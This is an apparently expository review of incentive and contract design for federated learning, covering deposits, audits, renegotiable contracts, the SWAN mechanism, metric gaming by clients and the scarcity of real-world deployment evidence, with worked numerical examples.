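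The trade-off appears only when clients' data differ, because the method treats unusual updates as suspicious. A rare-disease hospital would again be among the first clients removed. For the income records, the lower threshold is better if the server can also take deposits. It catches 86% of liars without removing any honest clients. A larger deposit can make up for the liars it misses, but not for the one in nine honest clients that the higher threshold removes.

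Madabushi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that clients do best by being honest. The simulated dishonest clients also didn't adapt their behavior to avoid detection. A real client that skipped training could delay its reply so that its response time looked normal, or build up a good record and then stop training.

### Paying more in the early rounds

If poor data early in training can cause lasting damage, the server should want its best clients to join at the start. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Reward Right Time for Federated Learning*, design a contract menu to encourage this. Each offer specifies an amount of effort, a time to join and a reward, and early effort earns more. In trials on two image collections, the mechanism reached similar accuracy to other incentive schemes with up to 47.6% fewer clients. Nguyen and colleagues also report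 an improvement of up to 300% in the time to finish training, which presumably means that training finished several times faster.

The mechanism determines which clients join and when, but it doesn't ensure that they do the work. The paper assumes in a footnote that clients report their updates truthfully, and suggests trusted hardware or a reputation system in case they don't. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) still lists it as an open problem to find incentives that reflect timing, resist manipulation and have low enough overhead to be enforced in real time.

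High early pay also conflicts with reputation, which works best when clients still have a lot to gain later. The server can reward early work and still leave clients something to lose by crediting the money early and paying part of it at the end. If it holds back 6 cents from each of a client's first five payments, it builds up a 30-cent deposit without asking the client for money in advance. A client that later fails an audit loses the amount held back so far.

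### Changing the terms midway

Over many rounds the server also learns about clients' types. In Tan and colleagues' renegotiable contracts, the server reviews its observations after 25 of 50 rounds and proposes new terms to any client that differs from what it expected. A client that refuses keeps its old contract.

Tan and colleagues simulated 45 clients and report that the server's payoff was up to 45.76% higher than under other methods. That figure is the average gain over four methods on the hardest image dataset, with different data at each client. The most informative comparison is with the same contract without renegotiation, over which the gain ranged from 0.6% to 28% in six tests and was below 5% in four of them.

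The simulated clients don't anticipate the review, but real ones might. They would then hide low costs for fear of harder terms later, which economists call the *ratchet effect*. In the earlier two-type menu, a client could supply 36 samples for 40 cents or 4 samples for 8 cents. A client with the low cost of 1 cent per sample makes 4 cents from either offer. Suppose the server has a second job for the same clients and remembers their choices. It offers those that took the large contract 36 cents for 36 samples, which leaves them no profit. It offers the others, whose cost it believes is 2 cents per sample, 18 cents for 9 samples.

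A cheap client that chose the small contract in the first job makes 4 + 9 = 13 cents over the two jobs, while one that chose the large contract makes 4. To keep cheap clients from choosing the small contract, the server has to pay 49 cents instead of 40 for the 36 samples in the first job. It then earns 46.5 cents per client over both jobs. It would earn 48 if it could commit to posting the original menu twice.

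Each additional job adds 9 cents to what the server must pay a cheap client to reveal its type. With four jobs after the first, the server would have to pay 76 cents for the first 36 samples. Those samples cost an expensive client only 72 cents, so it would take the large contract once and leave, and the server could no longer tell the two types apart by the contracts they choose.

The scheme by Tan and colleagues lets a client keep its old contract, which protects the client until the end of the project but not in the next one. A client that expects more projects may slow down its replies or report weaker hardware than it has. Fixing the terms for several projects in advance would reduce this problem, but any terms that turned out to be wrong would stay in place.

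### When clients cannot observe the server

Clients can't observe the server's effort either. A server may promise to tune the model, combine updates carefully and audit fairly, but clients see only the results. In *The Force of Compensation, A Multi-stage Incentive Mechanism Model for Federated Learning*, Xu, Nanda and colleagues give the example of a medical association whose hospitals supply lung scans to an image recognition company. The association can't see how hard the company works on the model, just as the company can't see how carefully the hospitals prepare the scans.

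In the model by Xu and colleagues, the client pays the server, as a hospital group might pay a technology company. Training has several stages, and both sides choose their effort in each. If a stage succeeds, the client gains a more valuable model and pays the server an agreed reward, and training continues. If it fails, the contract ends. A reward promised for a late stage also motivates the server in earlier stages, because those must succeed first. Xu and colleagues conclude that the client should pay nothing at the start and give the server the whole gain from the final stages.

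The paper's example has three stages worth 1, 2 and 3 to the client. The chance of success in a stage is 0.6 times the sum of the client's and server's efforts, and each side's cost is the square of its own effort. In the published solution, the client pays the server 0, 0.41 and 3 for the three stages. The last payment is the third stage's full value, so the client has no reason to work in that stage and its effort there is zero. Solving the same equations while letting the client keep some of that value gives a better contract.

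| Rewards to the server in stages 1, 2 and 3 | Client's effort in stage 3 | Chance of completing all stages | Client's expected payoff | Server's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published: 0, 0.41, 3 | 0 | 10% | 0.361 | 0.158 |
| Corrected: 0, 0.75, 1.5 | 0.45 | 13% | 0.477 | 0.231 |

Both sides gain from splitting the last reward. Xu and colleagues missed this because every alternative they compared gave the server the full 3 in the final stage. Paying late is still right, but when both sides' effort matters, both need a share of the final gain.

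Late payment also requires trust in whoever holds the money. In April 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind Gauntlet, left Bittensor and accused the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of suspending token payments to its projects. Steeves denied having the power to do so. He said he had sold some of his tokens in those projects because they weren't running, and that this changed the payments as any sale would. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports both accounts but doesn't settle which is right. The network's main token fell 15% on the day of the announcement, so participants who held it lost money no matter how well they had trained.

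Gauntlet lets peers check some of the server's work, because they can read the updates and the validator posts its scores on the blockchain. Validators also deposit tokens that they can lose for dishonest scoring. But in the version that trained the 1.2-billion-parameter model, only the validator with the largest deposit supplied the list of peers whose updates counted. Hospitals can't publish their updates for others to check, so they would need an independent auditor with access to the scores, and an account outside the server's control to hold deposits and delayed pay.

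## Testing a mechanism before relying on it

Independent auditors and held-back pay are of little use if the contract rewards the wrong behaviour. A server can find many such faults with simple arithmetic or a small simulation before it pays anyone. The server should check who measures each number in the contract, what happens if the contract's assumptions are wrong, what clients could gain by cheating, how much the server would earn with a simpler contract, and who the contract leaves out.

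### Who measures each number

Suppose a server plans to pay each hospital a rate per example, multiplied by its model's validation accuracy, and to keep the hospital's deposit if it fails an audit.

| Number in the contract | Who supplies it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Examples used | The hospital | The hospital overstates the count |
| Validation accuracy | The server | The test patients differ from the patients the model is for |
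| Audit result | The server | The server fails honest hospitals and keeps their deposits |
| Cost per example, which sets the rate | The server's own estimate | Hospitals with higher costs refuse |

The example count is the weakest point in the payment formula because the hospital reports it. The server needs to check any self-reported number independently or remove it from the formula. Costs are easier to overlook because many papers treat them as known, so the formula can include a cost that nobody has measured.

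### If the assumptions are wrong

The server should recalculate its earnings with different shares of each client type and with higher costs than it expects. The earlier menu for clients with costs of 1 and 2 cents per sample earns the server 24 cents per client if those estimates are right, but 16 if the high-cost clients' costs are above the estimate and they refuse it. A single offer aimed at the low-cost clients earns 18 in either case. The menu is therefore better unless the chance that the estimate is too low is at least 75%.

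The menu with a safety margin earns 23, so it beats the original if the chance of a small underestimate is above one in eight.

### Simulated clients that look for loopholes

Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya distinguish obedient clients, which follow the protocol regardless of what they gain, from rational ones, which break it when they would gain more by doing so. They call obedience unrealistic in practice. They also criticise designs that let clients leave only between rounds, because real clients can drop out at any time.

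The server can test a design in simulation by letting one client try false reports, lower effort and extra accounts while all the others stay honest. If any of these pays more than honest work, the design has a flaw. If none does, the server should let all the clients adjust their behavior in turn, because cheating may become profitable once others cheat.

Some studies let clients make only one strategic decision. In *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026) let clients leave if the shared model doesn't serve them well enough. Each client reports how its benefit depends on its weight in the average, and the lowest benefit it would accept. The server then looks for weights that keep every client participating.

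Suppose a hospital gets 80% accuracy with a weight of 5% and 84% with a weight of 20%. It would stay for 80%, but if it claims to need 84%, the server has to give it four times the weight, which leaves less for the others. Yashwanth and colleagues assume truthful reports in their main analysis and discuss inflated demands in an appendix. A server would need to simulate inflated demands before using the method with rival hospitals.

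### A fair benchmark

The menu's apparent advantage depends on the benchmark. In the example, a uniform contract of 25 samples for 50 cents attracts both types and earns the server 10 cents per client, so the menu earns 140% more. The best single offer earns 18 cents per client, which reduces the menu's advantage to 33%. Ding and colleagues' headline saving came from a comparison with a weak uniform contract of this kind.

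First-best earnings are 27 cents, so the menu closes two-thirds of the gap between the best simple offer and the first-best. This fraction is more informative than either percentage because it also shows how much a better design could still gain.

### Who is left out

A contract can raise average accuracy while harming patients at the clients it excludes. Suppose a model is right for 90% of ordinary patients and 80% of patients with a rare disease, who make up 2% of the test set. The server then changes its terms, and the hospital that treats the rare disease leaves. If accuracy rises to 91% for ordinary patients and falls to 50% for rare-disease patients, overall accuracy still rises, from 89.8% to 90.2%.

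The server should therefore report accuracy separately for each group. It can ask excluded clients to test the finished model on their own data, and they have little reason to lie if no payment depends on the answer. Researchers often don't report results by group. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* reviewed 22 studies and found that none explicitly reported a formal analysis of subgroups or fairness.

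### SWAN and its 352% gain

*Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism called SWAN. Clients can get the model by training it or buying it, and the buyers' payments fund the trainers' rewards. The paper reports up to 352.42% more social welfare (the total payoff of the clients and the platform) and a 93.07% cut in extra incentive costs (the money the platform has to add when the buyers' payments don't cover the rewards).

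Both figures compare SWAN with the theoretical optimum of ordinary federated learning, in which only the clients that train receive the model. Suppose a model is worth 10 to each of twenty clients, and training it would cost five of them 4 each and the other fifteen 12 each.

| Who gets the model | Total value | Training cost | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the five that train | 50 | 20 | 30 |
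| All twenty | 200 | 20 | 180 |

Welfare is six times as high, although the same five clients trained the same model. The price only moves money from buyers to trainers, so giving the model away would produce the same welfare if the five still trained it. The comparison therefore mostly measures the benefit of wider access. It also favours SWAN on incentive costs, since ordinary federated learning has no buyers to help fund the rewards.

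The two figures come from an experiment in which 20 Raspberry Pis (small, cheap computers) connected over Wi-Fi trained a simple classifier on a total of 2,600 MNIST digits. All the clients had similar data. The model had to reach a test loss of 1.35. If this is the usual cross-entropy loss, a model at that loss gives the right digit a typical probability of about 26%, compared with 10% for guessing.

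The devices were real, but Li and colleagues chose the costs and the value of the model. They set the value at 40 divided by the sixteenth power of the error, so reducing the error by 1% makes the model 17% more valuable. They say their main findings hold for other formulas, but the percentages depend on this one. As participation costs varied in a harder test on CIFAR-10, where clients' data differed, welfare rose by 89.94% and incentive costs fell by 67.51%.

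Li and colleagues also compared SWAN with two other mechanisms that let clients buy the model, which is a fairer test. SWAN produced more welfare at every cost level, although the others came close when training costs were low. One of the two charged buyers the model's full value, which left them no gain, so a lower flat price would have been a stronger benchmark.

In the example with twenty clients, a flat price of 1.1 and a flat reward of 3.3 would already produce the full welfare of 180. SWAN's advantage over such flat terms is that it helps clients coordinate. Its rewards depend on how many clients train, so a client can have a reason to start before the others do, whereas under flat terms all of them might wait.

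### What a client could gain by cheating

When welfare is positive, SWAN sets the price and rewards so that every client ends up with an equal share of it. If U is the model's value, C a client's training cost, W total welfare and N the number of clients, then

price = U − W/N

reward = C − U + W/N

In the example, buyers pay 1 and trainers receive 3, so every client ends up with 9. But the reward depends on C, and the mechanism has no way to find out a client's costs. The table shows the published formulas applied to one trainer while the others stay honest, assuming that the lowest possible welfare is zero and that the platform doesn't detect cheating.

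| What the trainer does | Its payoff |
|---|---|
| Trains honestly | 9 |
| Buys the model instead | 7.2 |
| Trains, but claims a cost of 7 | 11.85 |
| Joins without training, and the model hardly suffers | 13 |
| Enrols twice with the same data | 11.7 |

SWAN discourages clients from buying when they should train, as it was designed to do, but it still needs a way to learn costs, verify training and confirm identities. Li and colleagues leave for future work clients that use only part of their data and clients that value the model differently.

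### When more clients make the model worse

In SWAN's model, a new client can make the shared model worse and so discourage others from joining. If all clients' data come from the same source, the error is proportional to

(1 / K²) · Σ (1 / D_k)

where K is the number of clients that train and D_k is the number of examples client k holds. This formula fits an average that gives every client equal weight. Standard federated averaging weights clients by their number of examples, and so does the training objective printed in the same paper. With those weights, the error would be proportional to one divided by the total number of examples.

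The next table compares the two rules using the client sizes from the MNIST experiment, with the error of the five largest clients set to 100.

| Clients that train | Error with equal weights | Error with weights by data size |
|---|---|---|
| Five with 300 examples each | 100 | 100 |
| The same five and one with 50 | 153 | 97 |
| The same five and three with 50 each | 180 | 91 |
| The same five and ten with 50 each | 144 | 75 |

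Standard averaging weights clients by data size. With those weights, small clients always help in this setting, so a server that uses standard averaging could exclude them for no reason. In the experiment, the measured error rose when the first small clients joined. Equal averaging in the prototype would explain the rise, but it may have another cause.

When clients' data differ strongly, SWAN's theory excludes the smaller clients from training. This did little harm to coverage in the CIFAR-10 test, because each small client held one class of image and the largest held all ten. Excluding a small hospital with the only scans of a rare disease would leave that disease out of the training data. The reported test loss covers all the images together, so it does not show how well the model performs on each class.

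### When the score improves but the model doesn't

A server may pay clients for a score that doesn't measure what the server wants. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) separates the metric, which is the score the server sees, from welfare, which is how well the model serves its purpose. It defines *gaming* as an action that raises the metric without raising welfare.

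Their *manipulability index* is the largest value, over all the actions a client could take, of

gain in the metric / (gain in welfare + ε)

Losses count as zero, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If an action raises the metric by 4 points and welfare by 2, the ratio is about 2. If welfare doesn't rise, the ratio is 40 with an ε of 0.1 and 400 with an ε of 0.01. The index can therefore compare two designs that use the same ε, but its absolute size means little. It also doesn't distinguish useless actions from harmful ones.

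Two further measures show what happens to welfare:

Price of Gaming = (welfare if all are honest − welfare with gaming) / welfare if all are honest

Price of Cooperation = (welfare with cooperation − welfare without) / size of welfare without

Despite its name, a positive Price of Cooperation is good. It would be positive for hospitals that agree on how to label scans and negative for hospitals that agree to hide errors. Kim and colleagues suggest estimating these measures by running the system with scripted honest, gaming and cooperating clients, or by comparing logs before and after a rule change.

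An experiment tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The server published a score for five of the ten classes, and nine of the 30 clients ignored the other five classes and overfitted to the public test.

| Accuracy | All clients honest | 30% gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Public score, on five classes | 86.8% | 97.2% |
| Hidden test, on the other five classes | 89.8% | 86.2% |
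| Whole test set | 87.7% | 88.8% |

The Price of Gaming was 4%. However, if the last two rows come from the same balanced test set, accuracy on the five published classes also rose on that set, from about 85.6% to 91.4%. If so, more than half of the gain in the public score was real, and overall accuracy improved. The result still counts as a loss because Kim and colleagues define welfare as accuracy on the other five classes. The server's operator has to decide which patients matter most before judging whether clients are gaming the score.

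In a more abstract simulation, gaming by 30% of clients cut welfare from 95% to 33%. The metric also fell, from 95% to 36%, which an operator would have noticed, although Kim and colleagues say that it still looked healthy. The clothing experiment is therefore better evidence that gaming can go undetected.

### Monitoring for gaming

Kim and colleagues advise servers to combine public tests with hidden ones, and to publish scores late or only in broad bands. Their proof that this reduces manipulability assumes that clients can raise the hidden score only by improving the model. In the simulation, reducing the public test's weight from 100% to 20% cut the gap between metric and welfare from 5.8 to 1.1 points. But welfare also fell from 34.1% to 30.9%, and participation from 67% to 60%, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that a contract has improved.

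Kim and colleagues also describe a range of penalties that deter gaming without deterring helpful cooperation. Suppose gaming earns a client 4 more than honest work and adds 40 percentage points to its expected rate of detected violations. A penalty above 10 deters it. If cooperation earns 3 more but adds 20 points, perhaps because similar updates look suspicious, clients will cooperate up to a penalty of 15, so any penalty between 10 and 15 works. If cooperation also adds 40 points, clients stop cooperating at 7.5, which is too low to deter gaming, so no penalty works. Kim and colleagues state that the lower limit never exceeds the upper one, but this example meets their conditions and contradicts that claim. A server in this position needs audits that better distinguish cooperation from gaming.

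The recommended way to use a limited audit budget is to choose clients one at a time, each time picking the one whose audit would reduce gaming most given those already chosen. If each further audit adds less than the one before, this achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction. Small audits give imprecise estimates of the Price of Gaming. When the server audited 10% of clients, the estimate typically varied by 2.2 percentage points, which is large next to the 4% loss in the clothing experiment. Auditing half the clients reduced the variation to 0.6 points.

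The early warning system monitors for falling participation, unstable participation, and a growing cluster of clients with related anomalies. If all three appear, the server switches to stricter audits and more robust tests, and it switches back only after participation has recovered. This rule is designed to detect a chain of departures and could miss free-riding, so the server should also raise an alarm when the public score rises and the hidden score falls.

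Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated clients follow fixed strategies and don't learn or create extra identities. The clothing experiment also ran on a single machine. It shows how much damage certain kinds of gaming can do, but not whether clients would choose them under a given contract.

### How much of the evidence is simulated

Medical reviews give the clearest counts of how often researchers test federated learning outside a simulation. Pitsik, Shishkin and colleagues (2026), in *Federated learning in healthcare*, found that only 25 of 772 papers (3.2%) described real deployments. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* classed 8.8% of its 68 studies as real distributed systems. Half split datasets artificially among simulated clients, and 47.1% simulated clients that corresponded to real institutions. In the cardiovascular review, 9 of 22 studies used real data from several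 sites.

Papers don't always make clear whether a system has only been simulated or is in operational use. Santos and Keane (2026), in *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*, propose a six-level scale from simulation to operational use, and want authors to state their work's level in the abstract.

These counts cover federated learning in general, and there is less evidence about incentives. *Decentral and Incentivized Federated Learning Frameworks* (2022) screened 422 publications on systems that combine blockchains with rewards, examined 40 in detail and found none ready for production.

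Some researchers have built prototypes. *Incentive Mechanism Design for Unbiased Federated Learning with Randomized Client Participation* (2023) describes a test on 40 Raspberry Pis, but the researchers drew each client's costs and the value it placed on the model from a probability distribution. As with SWAN, a prototype like this tests the computing and communication, but it can't show whether an owner would accept the payment, because the devices have no owners with costs of their own.

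Tests with people are rarer still, and these reviews don't count trials with paid participants. Gauntlet is the main example, but it trained on public text instead of private data. *A Multi-Player Game for Studying Federated Learning Incentive Schemes* offers a cheaper option, a game in which people play clients under different reward schemes. Such a game can reveal strategies that the designers overlooked, but the players don't risk their own patients' data or their employer's money.

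### What simulation cannot show

A simulation can prove that a contract has a flaw by finding one profitable way for clients to cheat. But it tests only the kinds of cheating its designers chose to include, so it can't prove that the contract is safe. The designers also choose the clients' costs, so the simulation can't show what payment a real hospital would accept for its data or whether the hospital would trust the server to pay.

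Simulations also leave out many technical failures. According to *Benchmarking Federated Learning in Edge Computing Environments* (2026), they typically assume stable connections and ideal hardware, so they may overestimate real performance. In a real deployment, a lost connection can look like skipped work, so a deadline that every honest client meets in a simulation might leave many honest phone owners unpaid.

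In the real deployments that Pitsik and colleagues reviewed, federated models generally performed almost as well as models trained on centralised data, and the remaining obstacles were mainly infrastructure and organisation. These results show that hospitals can make the training work, but not which payments would persuade more of them to join or to label their scans carefully.

A small paid pilot would provide some of that evidence. The server could offer the new contract to half the clients, chosen at random, and a simple posted price to the rest. It would train a separate model for each half and compare the two models' costs and their accuracy for each group of patients. The payments should be as large as those planned for the full system, because clients that behave honestly for a few cents may not do so for thousands of dollars.
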